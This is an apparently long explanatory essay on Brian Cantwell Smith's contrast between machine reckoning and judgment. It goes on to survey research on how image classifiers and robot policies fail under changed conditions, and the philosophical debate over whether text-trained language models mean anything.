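Smith thinks deep learning, the second wave, does better because it begins below the level of ready-made concepts. An image network starts with thousands of pixel values and finds weak statistical relations among huge numbers of them. He compares the world to an archipelago, where the number of islands depends on how large a rock has to be to count as one. The number is uncertain because the sea floor rises and falls in more detail than the word "island" can capture, not because the language is careless. A network with many dimensions can keep some of that detail.

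Much of the detail then disappears when the network produces a label. Hauser calls this step conceptual collapse, and gives the example of a system that reduces everything it has computed about a person to a single credit score. On this account, explaining a network's decision in ordinary words doesn't help much, because doing so collapses the detail again.

The island example also suggests why reasoning with concepts should stay answerable to the situation. Suppose a traveller reasons that the ferry stops at every island, that the rock ahead is an island, and that the ferry will therefore stop there. The reasoning is valid, but the word "island" leaves out things that matter to a ferry, such as the depth of the water and whether there is anywhere to land. Further reasoning won't recover those facts, so the traveller has to look at the rock again.

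Smith's statements are more general than the example. He doesn't think formal logic is an adequate model of rationality. In his book he defines judgment as thought "appropriate to the situation in which it is deployed", and he expands this to "appropriate and accountable to the situation" in the abstract of a talk at the Santa Fe Institute. He also tells people who use AI systems that lack genuine intelligence to take responsibility for every way of registering the world, every inferential step and every piece of data that the systems rely on. In these statements, Smith holds the reasoner, or the person using it, answerable for the whole course of an inference. He does not prescribe a check against the world at each step in them, or mention the accumulation of small errors, which is a common reason for checking a language model's reasoning step by step.

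### The swapped USB stick

Between the two waves, a movement tried to fix symbolic AI by tying systems to their bodies and surroundings, as Brooks did with his robots. Smith thought this was important but not enough. His argument, which Drossbucket's *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* quotes at length, is about an everyday computer.

1. A user plugs a USB stick into slot A and clicks a button that tells the computer to copy a file to the stick in slot A.
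2. Just before the computer carries out the command, a trickster pulls out the stick and puts in another.
3. The computer copies the file to the trickster's stick.
4. The copy succeeds, and the computer registers nothing wrong.

The user meant one particular stick, but the computer responded to whatever fitted the description "what is in the drive", and for a moment those were different. Smith says the computer not only missed the swap but has no resources for understanding the two situations as different. A closer connection to the slot wouldn't help, because there need be no physical difference for the computer to detect at the moment of copying. He thinks representation exists to deal with cases like this, by holding a system accountable to things beyond its immediate causal contact, with the help of a large network of social practices.

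Many USB sticks carry serial numbers, so the computer could store the number when the user clicks the button and check it before copying. That would catch this trickster, but not one who had forged the number, and Smith could say that the computer was still matching a description, only a longer one. A perfect forgery would fool the user too, but unlike the computer, she can make sense of having been fooled. If she finds her own stick in the trickster's pocket an hour later, she will conclude that the file went to the wrong place, even though everything looked right at the time.

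Part of this ability seems possible for a machine. A program could keep a record of each stick, note that the connection broke for half a second, and treat the stick's identity as uncertain until it had more evidence. If it later found the original stick elsewhere, it could mark the earlier copy as misdelivered. Such a program would represent a particular thing while out of contact with it, which an ordinary copying command does not do. So the example shows that coupling isn't enough, but it doesn't show that what's missing is something no computer could have, or yet that it is caring.

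### What judgment requires

Smith calls what computers do "reckoning", by which he means skilled manipulation of representations by systems that cannot themselves hold those representations to account. People can interpret the output as being about kidneys or USB sticks, but the system doesn't understand what the output is about. Smith applies the word to deep learning as well as symbolic AI. He doesn't mean it as an insult, since he expected reckoning systems to change the world.

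Judgment demands much more. The traveller who met the wall on Mill Lane shows what most of the requirements amount to.

- Telling appearance from reality. She knows that the line on her map is one thing and the lane another.
- Deference. When the two disagree, she lets the lane overrule the map.
- Grasping what is possible. She knows that a road can close, and that a wall cannot be both there and not there.
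- Commitment. She holds herself to getting the world right, and does not settle for a map that is merely consistent.
- Stakes. It matters to her whether she is right.
- A sense of self. She understands that she is the one who holds a view of the street, and that she may have taken a wrong turning.

Smith argues that the last requirement is essential because nothing can take an object to be an object until it takes itself to be a knower. On a plain reading, this seems correct. To treat a mismatch as its own mistake, a system needs some way to represent that the mistake was its own. It is much less clear how rich that sense of self has to be. A program that labels an entry in its memory as unreliable has a very thin version of it.

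Smith adds that judgment is dispassionate and deliberate, and that it rests on ethical commitment and responsible action. He compares it to the Greek idea of phronesis, or practical wisdom, and mentions prudence and even virtue. He doesn't reserve judgment for human beings, and he knows that people often fall short of it, but he considers it the standard that human thinking should aim for.

### Giving a damn

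The demand that error should matter owes a great deal to John Haugeland, who also co-wrote the soft-drink machine example. Haugeland thought the trouble with AI is that computers "don't give a damn". Smith adopts the phrase, and Hauser calls Haugeland a major influence on Smith.

Haugeland also thought that many things are what they are because of the larger pattern they belong to. Toribio recounts Haugeland's example of the queen in chess, which is a queen because of the rules and the game, not the wood it is made of. Similarly, moving a rook diagonally is an error only within the game, and somebody has to hold the players to the rules. In a match between two chess programs, it is people who insist on the rules and mind if a program breaks them. Smith says more generally that computers represent the world in ways that matter to us and not to them.

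Smith uses "caring" to mean something narrower than having needs. The second traveller at the wall, who insisted that the map was right, cared a great deal about catching her train, but she lacked what Smith calls "dispassionate passion", a commitment to the truth that leaves a person open to finding out she is wrong. A bacterium that will die without food has something at stake, but that doesn't mean it cares whether it has represented the food correctly. Nor would Smith count a machine as caring just because it had a battery to keep charged or a reward to pursue.

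### Would reliable correction do as well?

The navigation service that deleted Mill Lane doesn't care about the lane, yet its map is now more accurate than the anxious traveller's. If the goal is accuracy, it seems enough for a system to correct itself reliably, whether or not it cares about the truth.

Smith's defenders can reasonably answer that any correction procedure covers only some kinds of error. With the check code, for example, if one cosmic ray turns a one into a zero and a second turns a zero into a one, the count is still 19 and the damage goes unnoticed. A mismatch also doesn't show whether the word or the code has changed. Somebody who cares about the stored data can become suspicious for a reason the code's designer never considered, such as a bank balance that looks far too high, and can find another copy. On this argument, caring keeps a system looking for errors after its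 prepared checks have run out.

That claim about what caring does could be false. If training a system to seek out disagreement between sources, for example, kept it looking just as widely, the system would be as accurate without caring about anything. Smith's argument doesn't rule this out. People also often fail to use the capacity for judgment they have. Hauser wishes Smith had said more about those failures, and points out that people were racist and sexist long before anyone found racism and sexism in algorithms. For a given task, a reckoning system that rarely errs may be a better choice than a person who could exercise judgment but doesn't.

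Smith can instead claim that even an accurate system doesn't understand what it is accurate about. He defines reckoning in terms of understanding, without mentioning error rates, which supports this reading. But then good performance could never count as evidence against his claim, which raises the question of what could.

### Testing for judgment

Researchers can test for several of the requirements. They can swap an object while it is out of a system's view and check whether the system distinguishes the replacement from the original. They can give the system evidence that contradicts what it learned and see which it follows. They can also put it in a setting where nobody has told it what the objects are, as the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark does with games whose rules the player has to work out. Each test covers a part of judgment, and a system might pass one and fail another.

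It is harder to test whether a system cares about the truth than whether it defers to the world. Smith sets out conditions for judgment but gives no procedure for finding out whether a machine meets the last few, although Hauser credits him with showing how to tell when a system is capable of judgment. Keer, writing on Drossbucket, similarly can't tell which parts of the book sketch a definite mechanism and which are placeholders for a future theory. People judge one another's commitment by behaviour, especially when honesty goes against a person's interests. A scientist who withdraws her own best-known result gives strong evidence that she cares about the truth. The same behaviour from a trained system is weaker evidence, because its developers may have rewarded exactly that. Behaviour can therefore show that a system defers to the world, but it leaves open whether the deference comes from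 anything Smith would call commitment.

### Truth and virtue

Smith's definition of judgment also includes ethical commitment, so it may combine two standards, one of which can be met without the other. A burglar might study a house carefully, correct an outdated floor plan, and admit at once when he has misjudged the family's routine. He defers to the world in everything that concerns the house, and he has a great deal at stake. His conduct is still wrong, but not because his thinking is poor.

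Smith would resist the separation. He rejects the usual view that reason is neutral and all commitment comes from the emotions. For him, reasoning well includes caring about getting things right. This seems true, but it establishes only a commitment to truth, which the burglar has. Smith also includes commitments to justice and humanity, and those need a further argument.

The wider definition makes more sense for deciding which tasks people should hand over to machines. In a talk at the University of Toronto's Centre for Ethics, Smith (2017) distinguished ethical consequence from ethical deliberation. A system that ranks asylum applications has ethical consequences whether or not it understands them. Deliberating about what would be right takes full judgment, and he thought we were likely to build only systems that reckon. Whether such decisions call for wisdom is a separate question from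 whether a system's beliefs answer to the facts.

Hauser observes that AI systems increasingly create parts of the social world, such as credit scores. This complicates deference, because what a system defers to matters as much as whether it defers. If every lender uses the same score, a person with a low one really cannot borrow, and anyone who defers to the facts has to accept that. But the score can correctly predict that lenders will turn her away and wrongly predict that she would fail to repay. A system that checked its scores only against lenders' decisions would constantly find them confirmed, even if she would have repaid.

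### Mitchell's assessment

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell knew Smith for more than thirty years and spoke at a symposium in his honour. She endorses nearly all of his case in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* (Mitchell, 2026). Smith wrote in 2019 that no approach to AI had begun to deal with what building judgment would involve, and she says this is still true. She grants that reckoning has since produced gold medals in mathematics competitions, complex code and fluent conversation.

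Mitchell borrows an image from a 2021 paper by Deborah Raji and colleagues, who took it from a *Sesame Street* picture book. Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world, sorted into rooms for categories such as carrots and things that can tickle you. He opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors. Mitchell says that however much data a system trains on, there will always be things outside it, and AI still can't deal with them reliably. She thinks people can, because they have a model of the world and of themselves in it.

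Her case combines empirical and philosophical claims. Experiments can test whether AI systems cope with unfamiliar situations and whether they contain models of the world, but a short memorial talk isn't the place to settle either question. Her claim that a chatbot has no self for which anything is at stake is philosophical, and she presents it as her own view.

Mitchell also argues that language models depend on human registration, because people have already divided up the world for them in text. This is an important fact about where their categories come from, but it is less damaging than it sounds, because people inherit most of their categories too. Ross cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's point that evolution and culture supply most of anyone's list of what exists. Smith allows whole language communities to share the work of registration. A system's ability to revise the categories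 it was given when they don't suit a particular case seems to matter more than their origin. Ross takes this ability to be Smith's condition for an autonomous system, one that can construct and reconstruct its own stock of objects.

In his book, Smith feared that people would rely on reckoning where a situation calls for judgment, and that they would be so impressed by reckoning that they came to expect no more than that from themselves. Mitchell shares both fears. They apply even if machines could in principle be capable of judgment, because people can still misjudge what a particular machine can do.

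### Meaning and mechanism

Smith's last book came out in May 2026. It grew out of a programming language he had designed in the 1980s, in which programs could represent and alter their own workings. In it he argues that the theory of computing rests on a confusion. A late 2024 draft of *Computational Reflections* describes computing as an interplay of meaning and mechanism. The mechanism is whatever the machine physically does. The meaning is what its states are about, and without it nobody could say that a computer had added two numbers or drawn up a work schedule. Because the number seven is abstract, a machine can only manipulate marks that stand for it.

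One of Smith's examples starts with a computer whose memory has two parts, one holding what people call the program and the other what they call the data. Changing either part while leaving the other alone makes the machine behave differently. People describe a change to the data as running the same program on new data, and a change to the program as running a new program on the same data. Smith points out that nothing in the patterns of bits justifies this distinction, which comes from the people interpreting them.

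Smith had already made the central complaint in a 2002 essay. According to the summary in University at Buffalo's *Philosophy of Computer Science* (2007), he held that none of the standard theories of computation succeeds, because none supplies a theory of meaning. *Computational Reflections* adds a longer diagnosis. According to the publisher's description on Penguin Shop, computer science borrowed words about meaning and used them for mechanisms, which then misled philosophers and AI researchers. "Representation", in its engineering sense of any useful internal encoding, seems to be one of these words.

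Terry Winograd, who wrote the blocks program SHRDLU, argues in his endorsement for Penguin Random House that generative AI produces "coherent hallucinations from tokens" and does not represent lived meaning, which makes it unsuitable for roles that need understanding, care and responsibility. The example of the divided memory shows only that a pattern of bits, considered alone, has no fixed interpretation, and the same is true of a pattern of firing neurons considered alone. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this and reply that a network's states get their content from what training selected them to do. Smith proposes replacing the theory of computing with one that covers every active, physically embodied system whose states are about something. Such a broad theory would have to explain what a system's history and its dealings with its surroundings contribute to meaning, and it could turn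 out to include some machines.

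## Image classifiers and robots under changed conditions, 2012 to 2026

Smith wanted a system to defer to the world when the world differs from what the system has learned. Researchers can measure part of this by training a network in one setting and testing it in another. They have done so for years with image classifiers, which assign a photograph to a category such as "cow". Deep networks took over this task after 2012, when one called AlexNet won a competition on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs from the web. Within a few years the best classifiers surpassed people on ImageNet by some measures, but they could still fail to recognize a cow on a beach.

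### Cows, camels and grass

Suppose a programmer trains a network to tell cows from camels, using photographs from one region. Most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand, so the background alone gives the right answer in 95 percent of the pictures. The animal's shape gives it in 85 percent, because some animals are far away or half hidden. She then tests the network on photographs from a coast where cows wander along the beach and camels graze in irrigated fields. There the background gives the right answer in only 10 percent of the pictures, while shape still gives it in 85 percent.

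A learner that uses only the more accurate predictor in its training data will classify pictures by their background. It scores 95 percent on held-out pictures from the training region and 10 percent on pictures from the coast, although it could have learned a rule that scores 85 percent in both places.

Using both features doesn't help. If their errors are independent, the background is right and the shape wrong in 0.95 × 0.15 of the training pictures, or about 14 percent. The reverse happens in 0.05 × 0.85, or about 4 percent. The background is therefore right in roughly three of every four disagreements, so even a learner that weighs the two features as well as possible will follow the background whenever they disagree. On the coast, the shape would be right in 98 percent of disagreements, but the training pictures contain no evidence of this.

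Adding training pictures from the coast could lead the classifier to rely on shape instead of background, while more pictures from the same region would only reinforce its reliance on background. If a fraction m of the training pictures comes from the coast, background predicts the correct label for a fraction 0.95 − 0.85m of the whole training set. When m exceeds about 12 percent, this falls below shape's accuracy of 0.85, and shape becomes the better predictor.

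Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use the term "shortcut" for a rule, like the one about grass, that does well on test data resembling the training data and fails elsewhere. They demonstrated one by training a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures of this kind, but it did no better than guessing when the researchers moved the shapes to other corners, because it had learned the positions. It could also have learned to count white pixels, since the moons were smaller, and testing it on similar pictures would not have shown which rule it had learned.

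In a more serious case, a classifier detected pneumonia well in X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly in X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more cases than others. Geirhos and colleagues describe a similar shortcut in rats, which seemed to find their way through a maze by telling its colours apart until the experimenters realised that the rats were smelling the paint.

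Shortcuts also make it harder to say what a network's states are about. If the "cow" output depends on grass, one could say that the network misrepresents a cow on the beach as a camel, or that it correctly detects grass and people have mislabeled its output. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the people who set the task decide which rule is the intended one. A theory that bases a state's content on what training selected for doesn't obviously settle which description is right, because selecting for cows and selecting for grass were nearly equivalent on the training data.

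### ImageNet, collected twice

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested image classifiers on new pictures that were as similar as possible to the original ImageNet pictures. They gathered 10,000 photographs from about the same years on Flickr, the main source of the originals, and gave paid annotators the same labelling instructions.

Every classifier did worse on the new pictures, with most losing between 11 and 14 percentage points. The best classifier's accuracy fell from 83 to 72 percent, and AlexNet's from 56.5 to 44. The newest networks lost slightly less than the older ones, and the ranking hardly changed. If a decade of competition had tuned the networks to the particular pictures in the old test, the newest should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder and that even this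 small difference lowered the networks' accuracy.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, then found a flaw in how the new pictures had been matched to the old. To make the two sets equally hard, Recht and colleagues had matched them on the share of annotators who agreed with a picture's label. With only about ten annotators per picture, that share was noisy, so unclear photographs could match clear ones by luck, and some had got into the new set this way. When 40 annotators looked at each picture, average agreement was 85 percent for the old set and 81 percent for the new one. Correcting for this left about 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point drop in accuracy unexplained.

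The rest of the drop in score may also have an ordinary cause. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (Anzaku, 2024) discusses the suggestion that the two sets differ in how many of their pictures could take more than one label. The ImageNet re-test is therefore much weaker evidence of failure to generalise than it first seemed, because a lower score on new cases may only mean that they are harder for everyone.

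### New hospitals and new cameras

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a benchmark of ten datasets in which conditions change as they do in practice, with new hospitals, countries, cameras or users. In one task, a network trained on photographs of European fields has to find the heads of wheat plants in photographs of North American fields. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes the heads harder for any network to pick out. To separate this difficulty from the effect of unfamiliarity, Koh and colleagues trained a second network partly on North American fields and tested both networks on the same North American wheat. The second network scored 63 percent and the first scored 50. The gap therefore came from unfamiliarity, although even the second network made many mistakes.

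They could not run this check on every dataset, but the drops were often large. A tumour detector was right on 93 percent of new slides from the hospitals that supplied its training data and on 70 percent of slides from another hospital. Networks that identify animals in pictures from camera traps (motion-triggered cameras) scored 47 at familiar sites and 31 at new ones, on a scale of 0 to 100 that reflects both missed animals and false alarms.

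Koh and colleagues also tried three training methods meant to make networks more robust, for example by penalising features that vary from one hospital to another. On the tumour slides, all three did worse than ordinary training. The methods clearly helped on only one dataset, of toxic online comments, where the best method raised accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy from 56 to 70 percent. Average accuracy over all comments was 92 percent.

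WILDS can't show how often a change of conditions lowers performance, because its makers left out datasets in which they found no substantial drop. One of the excluded datasets tested object recognition from cars in different places. Another covered police stops in New York, where predictions were much worse for some groups and districts, but networks trained specifically on those groups or districts did no better.

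### What broader training changed

Classifiers have since come to rely on much larger and more varied training data. A common starting point is CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on images and captions from the web. Developers can use it as it is or fine-tune it, meaning train it further for a particular task. According to *CATALOG* (2024), WildCLIP, a version fine-tuned for wildlife, correctly classified 91.7 percent of pictures from familiar camera sites and 84.5 percent from new ones.

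Even this gap of about seven points probably overstates the effect of unfamiliarity, because pictures from the second group of sites seem to be harder in themselves. *CATALOG* also reports results for two sizes of plain CLIP, not fine-tuned on either group, and both scored four to six points lower on the second. *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization* (2024) found that large general models, without any training on the task, could do about as well as the best specially trained classifier at both familiar and new sites.

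The problem has shrunk but persists. *WildIng* (2026) reports that CLIP-based wildlife models which rely only on visual features still often perform poorly in new regions, and that fine-tuning can make CLIP less general. The effect of fine-tuning depends on the method. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) describes an extra term in the training objective that improved CLIP's accuracy on satellite pictures from countries and years outside the training data. In November 2026, *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) still treated weaker performance at unseen sites as established, and tested its wildlife classifiers only on collections that were not used to train them.

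Geirhos and colleagues warned in 2020 that size alone would not remove shortcuts, which agrees with the arithmetic in the cows and camels example. Web data helps because it includes some pictures of cows on beaches, but fine-tuning on pictures from one region can make grass a good predictor of cows again.

### Robots that repeat a familiar movement

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot, whereas a classifier outputs only a label. Unlike the robots of Brooks and Steels, it usually learns by imitating demonstrations in which a person steers a robot through the task. Roboticists call the resulting rule for choosing movements a policy.

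Many groups compare their policies on LIBERO, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. The best policies succeed more than 90 percent of the time, but the test tasks differ from the training tasks only in that the objects start in very slightly different places. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, moved the target object by increasing distances and tested three well-known policies, OpenVLA and Physical Intelligence's π0 and π0.5. OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded when the object was moved more than 0.2 of the simulator's units. The newer π0.5 sometimes succeeded at distances up to about 0.4 units, but never beyond that.

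In other trials the researchers put a can of alphabet soup where the salad dressing had been, and the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing without replacing it, the arm closed its gripper on air. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the policies had memorised movements and understood neither the task nor the scene.

*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault in part of the benchmark. In tests with a changed instruction, the released software gave the policy the old instruction but scored it on the new one. A robot that followed the instruction it received would have failed the new task, and one that seemed unaffected by a rewording might never have received the new wording. The fault doesn't affect the displacement results, because those tests kept the instruction the same.

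Chen and colleagues fixed the fault and tested π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7, a policy from Nvidia. They separated changes that leave the right action the same from changes that call for a different one. If somebody repaints the bowl, the old movement still works. If somebody swaps the bowl and the plate, it doesn't. Averaged over LIBERO's four groups of tasks, their success rates come to:

| Change | Is the old movement still right? | π0.5 | GR00T-N1.7 |
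|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 96% | 93% |
| Instruction reworded | Yes | 96% | 92% |
| Object looks different | Usually | 87% | 77% |
| Objects swap places | No | 27% | 1% |
| Different task requested | No | 26% | 20% |

Averaging all these rows would make both policies look moderately robust, but they are robust to one kind of change and fragile under the other.

The reworded instructions were fairly gentle. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Yin and Zhang, 2026) used a harder set, which lowered the success rate of π0.5 from 93 to 74 percent and that of a smaller policy, SmolVLA, from 72 to 4 percent. Yet the policies' movements still tended to resemble those for the right task more than those for another. In a third policy, replacing a single internal signal with the one produced by the standard wording raised success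 from 60 to 96 percent. Information about the task had survived the rewording, but the part that controls the arm used it poorly. Millière and Buckner hold that representing something requires using information about it in a suitable way. If so, finding the information inside a network does not establish that the network represents the thing.

Chen and colleagues watched 381 runs of π0.5 under altered conditions to see what the robots did when they failed. In 69 percent of runs, the arm carried out a familiar behaviour from training, sometimes for the wrong task. In 27 percent it did what the new situation called for, or nearly so, and in 4 percent it flailed. In one set of nine trials, the researchers swapped the named object with another and then shifted the replacement by 10 centimetres. The arm went for the wrong object every time and followed it accurately to its new position, so the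 policy was tracking something in the scene, though not the object named in the instruction.

This complicates the common explanation that robots act on what they see and ignore what people tell them. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *APT* that a policy can learn to do without the instruction because a demonstration pairs hundreds of different images with one sentence. They trained the part of the network that produces movements on images alone before adding language, and reached an average of 27 percent on LIBERO-PRO, against 11 percent for π0.5. But instructions did affect π0.5's choice of movement in one group of Chen and colleagues' trials, where 21 of 30 runs switched from the old task to a different familiar one when given a new instruction. That task was also wrong, so the policy was not working out what the instruction required in the scene at hand.

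### What the demonstrations leave open

Chen and colleagues explain the failures by comparing two idealised policies. A grounded policy finds the object named in the instruction within the scene and computes a movement towards it. A lookup policy finds the training instruction most similar to the one it has been given and repeats the movement demonstrated for that training instruction.

Both π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7 learn by a method called flow matching. Training starts from random noise a₀ and mixes it with the demonstrated movement:

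a_t = (1 − t)a₀ + ta

Here t runs from 0, where there is only noise, to 1, where there is only the movement. The network sees the mixture and has to predict a − a₀, the direction from the noise to the movement. The loss is the squared error of that prediction, so the best possible prediction is the average direction given everything the network can see:

E[a − a₀ | a_t, t, s, ℓ]

Now suppose that every demonstration of "put the bowl on the plate" has the bowl on the left and the plate on the right. Once the network has the instruction, the scene tells it almost nothing more about the main movement. The average above is then nearly equal to

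E[a − a₀ | a_t, t, k(ℓ)]

which leaves out the scene. A lookup policy can therefore reach almost the same loss as a grounded one, and training has little reason to prefer either. The position of the bowl is like the position of the stars and moons. The argument shows that lookup is permitted, not that a network must learn it, and the nine trials with the shifted object show that π0.5 is not a pure lookup policy.

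The account does make a prediction. More demonstrations of the same kind should not help much, whereas a few that require different movements under the same instruction should. When Chen and colleagues went from a quarter of the original demonstrations to all of them, success on swapped objects and changed tasks stayed at least 34 points below success on the familiar versions. They then produced the missing kind of demonstration by mirroring the simulated scenes and the movements to match. They also made the network learn from each original and its counterpart in the same update, by adding the two losses:

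L = L(s, ℓ, a) + L(s′, ℓ, a′)

The two terms in the training objective have the same instruction but different actions, so a policy that ignores the scene can no longer fit both. In a comparison with equal amounts of training, training on both terms raised π0.5's success rate from 36 to 59 percent on swapped objects and from 21 to 28 percent on changed tasks.

The clearest result comes from tests on a real robot arm, in which each policy learned from 400 demonstrations. With the object in a new position, a policy trained on one layout succeeded in 3 of 40 trials. A policy trained on four layouts succeeded in 30, or 35 with the paired updates.

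In one attempt, the researchers mirrored some scenes from front to back, and success on the ordinary tasks fell from 94 to 24 percent. The mirrored scenes required different movements, but they looked so much like the originals on camera that the network could not distinguish them well enough to choose the right movement. The new demonstrations also help only with what they vary. After training with different destinations, π0.5 mostly stopped carrying the bowl to the old destination when told to take it elsewhere. It still picked up the bowl when told to pick up something else, because every instruction in that group of tasks had mentioned the bowl.

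All of this happens before the robot meets the changed scene, but correction can also happen during a task. In *Affordance Field Intervention*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used π0 to control a real arm putting a carrot in a pot. It succeeded in 17 of 20 trials normally, but in only 6 of 20 after they moved the carrot. They then added software that locates the target with separate vision models and detects when the gripper has almost stopped while still far from the target. The software backs the gripper up, has π0 propose movements from several nearby points, and picks the most promising one. Success with the moved carrot rose to 13 of 20. The combined system detects a failing attempt and makes a better one, but π0 itself learns nothing from the episode and would need the same help next time.

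### Kitchens the robot has never seen

π0.5 itself provides the best evidence against a general inability. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, put it on a wheeled robot with arms and tested it in three homes that were not in its training data. Told only to clean the kitchen or bedroom, it put dishes in the sink, wiped up spills and made beds, in tasks lasting 10 to 15 minutes. Its training data included about 400 hours from robots of this kind in other homes, but 97.6 percent of the examples in the first phase of training came from other sources, including other kinds of robots and the web.

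Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) report that its successor, *π0.7*, follows a wide range of instructions in unfamiliar kitchens and bedrooms. It folded a T-shirt on a type of robot for which it had no laundry data, about as well as expert human operators did on their first try with that robot. With a person coaching it step by step, it also loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer, an appliance it had not been trained to use. As part of the method, a second network uses the robot's current view to generate a picture of what the scene should look like a few moments later. The policy receives this picture, which ties the goal to the kitchen the robot is in.

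Google DeepMind (2025) reported similar progress, saying that its Gemini Robotics model performed more than twice as well as competing models on a test with new objects, instructions and surroundings.

π0.5 can clean an unfamiliar kitchen, but a version further trained on LIBERO fails when two objects on a simulated table change places. LIBERO paired each instruction with nearly the same movement every time, whereas in the home data the sink was in a different place in every house, so no stored movement would have worked for long. Cleaning a new kitchen requires new movements, which a pure lookup policy couldn't produce. The model's success there therefore counts strongly against the view that learned robots can only replay their training.

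A robot's success at putting dishes in the sink doesn't show which cues it relies on. A plate by the sink usually belongs in the sink, so a robot that does what people usually do with plates will look as capable as one that follows the instruction. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to ask for something unusual in the same kitchen, such as putting the clean plate in the drawer and leaving the dirty one on the counter.

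A robot also needs to recognise when it can't do what somebody has asked, for example because the object it was told to pick up is no longer there. Google DeepMind (2026) describes tests of whether Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, can predict that a task is impossible and ask a person for help when it is uncertain.

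## Can text alone connect words to things, 2020 to 2026

Unlike a robot with a camera, the large language models of 2020 had learned from text alone, yet they wrote fluently about bowls, tables and railway stations. Linguists and philosophers began to argue over whether those sentences were about anything, or whether readers supplied all of their meaning.

### The octopus on the cable

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on linguistic form has "a priori no way to learn meaning". They defined form as whatever people can observe of language, such as marks on paper or the bytes in a file, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. Under these definitions, a file of text contains the form but not the thing outside language that it relates to.

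Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands, who message each other through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is superb at finding statistical patterns. After listening for a long time, it cuts the cable and starts answering one castaway in place of the other. *To Dissect an Octopus*, a blog post about the debate, describes two tests they then set. In one, the castaway sends detailed instructions for a coconut catapult she has built and asks what her friend thinks. In the other, a bear is chasing her, and she has grabbed a couple of sticks and wants advice. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail, because it had never dealt with coconuts or bears.

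The story contains a prediction about performance and a claim about meaning. The prediction has failed for language models. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that models often give plausible answers to questions of this sort, and they would expect a superintelligent octopus to do even better. The octopus had heard only two people chatting, whereas a language model has read about levers, ropes and bear attacks. That difference could explain the models' success, but it suggests that the octopus needed more text, when the argument was supposed to show that no amount would be enough.

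The claim about meaning survives, because good answers could never have refuted it. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's version of the story, the castaways may never notice the switch, and it still seems that the octopus's messages mean nothing apart from what the castaways read into them. The argument is close to Searle's:

1. Meaning is a relation between words and something outside language.
2. A model trained on text receives only the words.
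3. Words alone don't determine what they are related to.
4. Therefore, the model cannot learn what the words mean.

Many current chatbots also learn from images and from people's ratings of their answers, so the second line no longer describes them exactly. But the argument still applies to what they learn from text alone.

### A word's place among other words

Piantadosi and Hill replied in 2022 that meaning need not involve a relation to things outside language. As Millière and Buckner report it, the argument starts from conceptual role semantics, the theory that a concept gets its meaning from its place in a network of other concepts. People use those concepts when they write, so text contains much evidence about how the concepts fit together. The performance of language models suggests that they have learned how the concepts fit together, and if so, on this theory they have learned meanings.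 In support of the theory, Piantadosi and Hill note that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful, although neither has a clear referent in the world.

Place names are harder for this theory to explain. Suppose two towns each have a market square, a station and a Mill Lane between them, and their guidebooks describe all three in the same words, so "Mill Lane" has the same role in both sets of guidebooks. If one council walls up its lane, the sentence "Mill Lane leads to the station" becomes false about that town but stays true about the other. Something besides the role of the words must therefore determine which lane a sentence is about. One could add the towns' names to the network, but would then have to explain how those names refer.

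Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that role may be enough for words like "and", which don't stand for anything in the world. Millière and Buckner raise a difficulty from within the theory. Ned Block, whose version Piantadosi and Hill draw on, required the network of concepts to connect sensory input with behaviour, and a model trained on text has neither in any straightforward sense. It is also unclear whether a statistical association between "bachelor" and "unmarried" amounts to inferring one from the other.

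### Inheriting a reference

Another reply draws on the work of Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, who in the 1970s developed externalism about reference, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Somebody names a thing, other people pick up the name, and a chain of uses connects later speakers to the original naming. A speaker at the end of the chain may know almost nothing about the thing named. For example, someone who has heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano only in passing may think he was French. Her belief is false, because Peano was Italian, but it is still about him. If her beliefs fixed what the name referred to, she would be talking about some Frenchman or about nobody.

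Mandelkern and Linzen apply this view to language models. They argue that the words in the training text are more than shapes because each has a history of people using it to talk about something. A person can refer to Peano, however little she knows about him, if she belongs to a community with the right history. A model can therefore do so too if it counts as part of that community. Millière and Buckner note this condition, which matters because reproducing words, as a photocopier does, is not enough for membership.

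Kripke himself also required each new speaker to intend to use the name for the same thing as the person she got it from. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that meaning in general requires intentions. The same expression can mean different things on different occasions, and the paper holds that only the speaker's intentions and other attitudes can determine what it means on a given occasion. It also holds that models don't have such attitudes.

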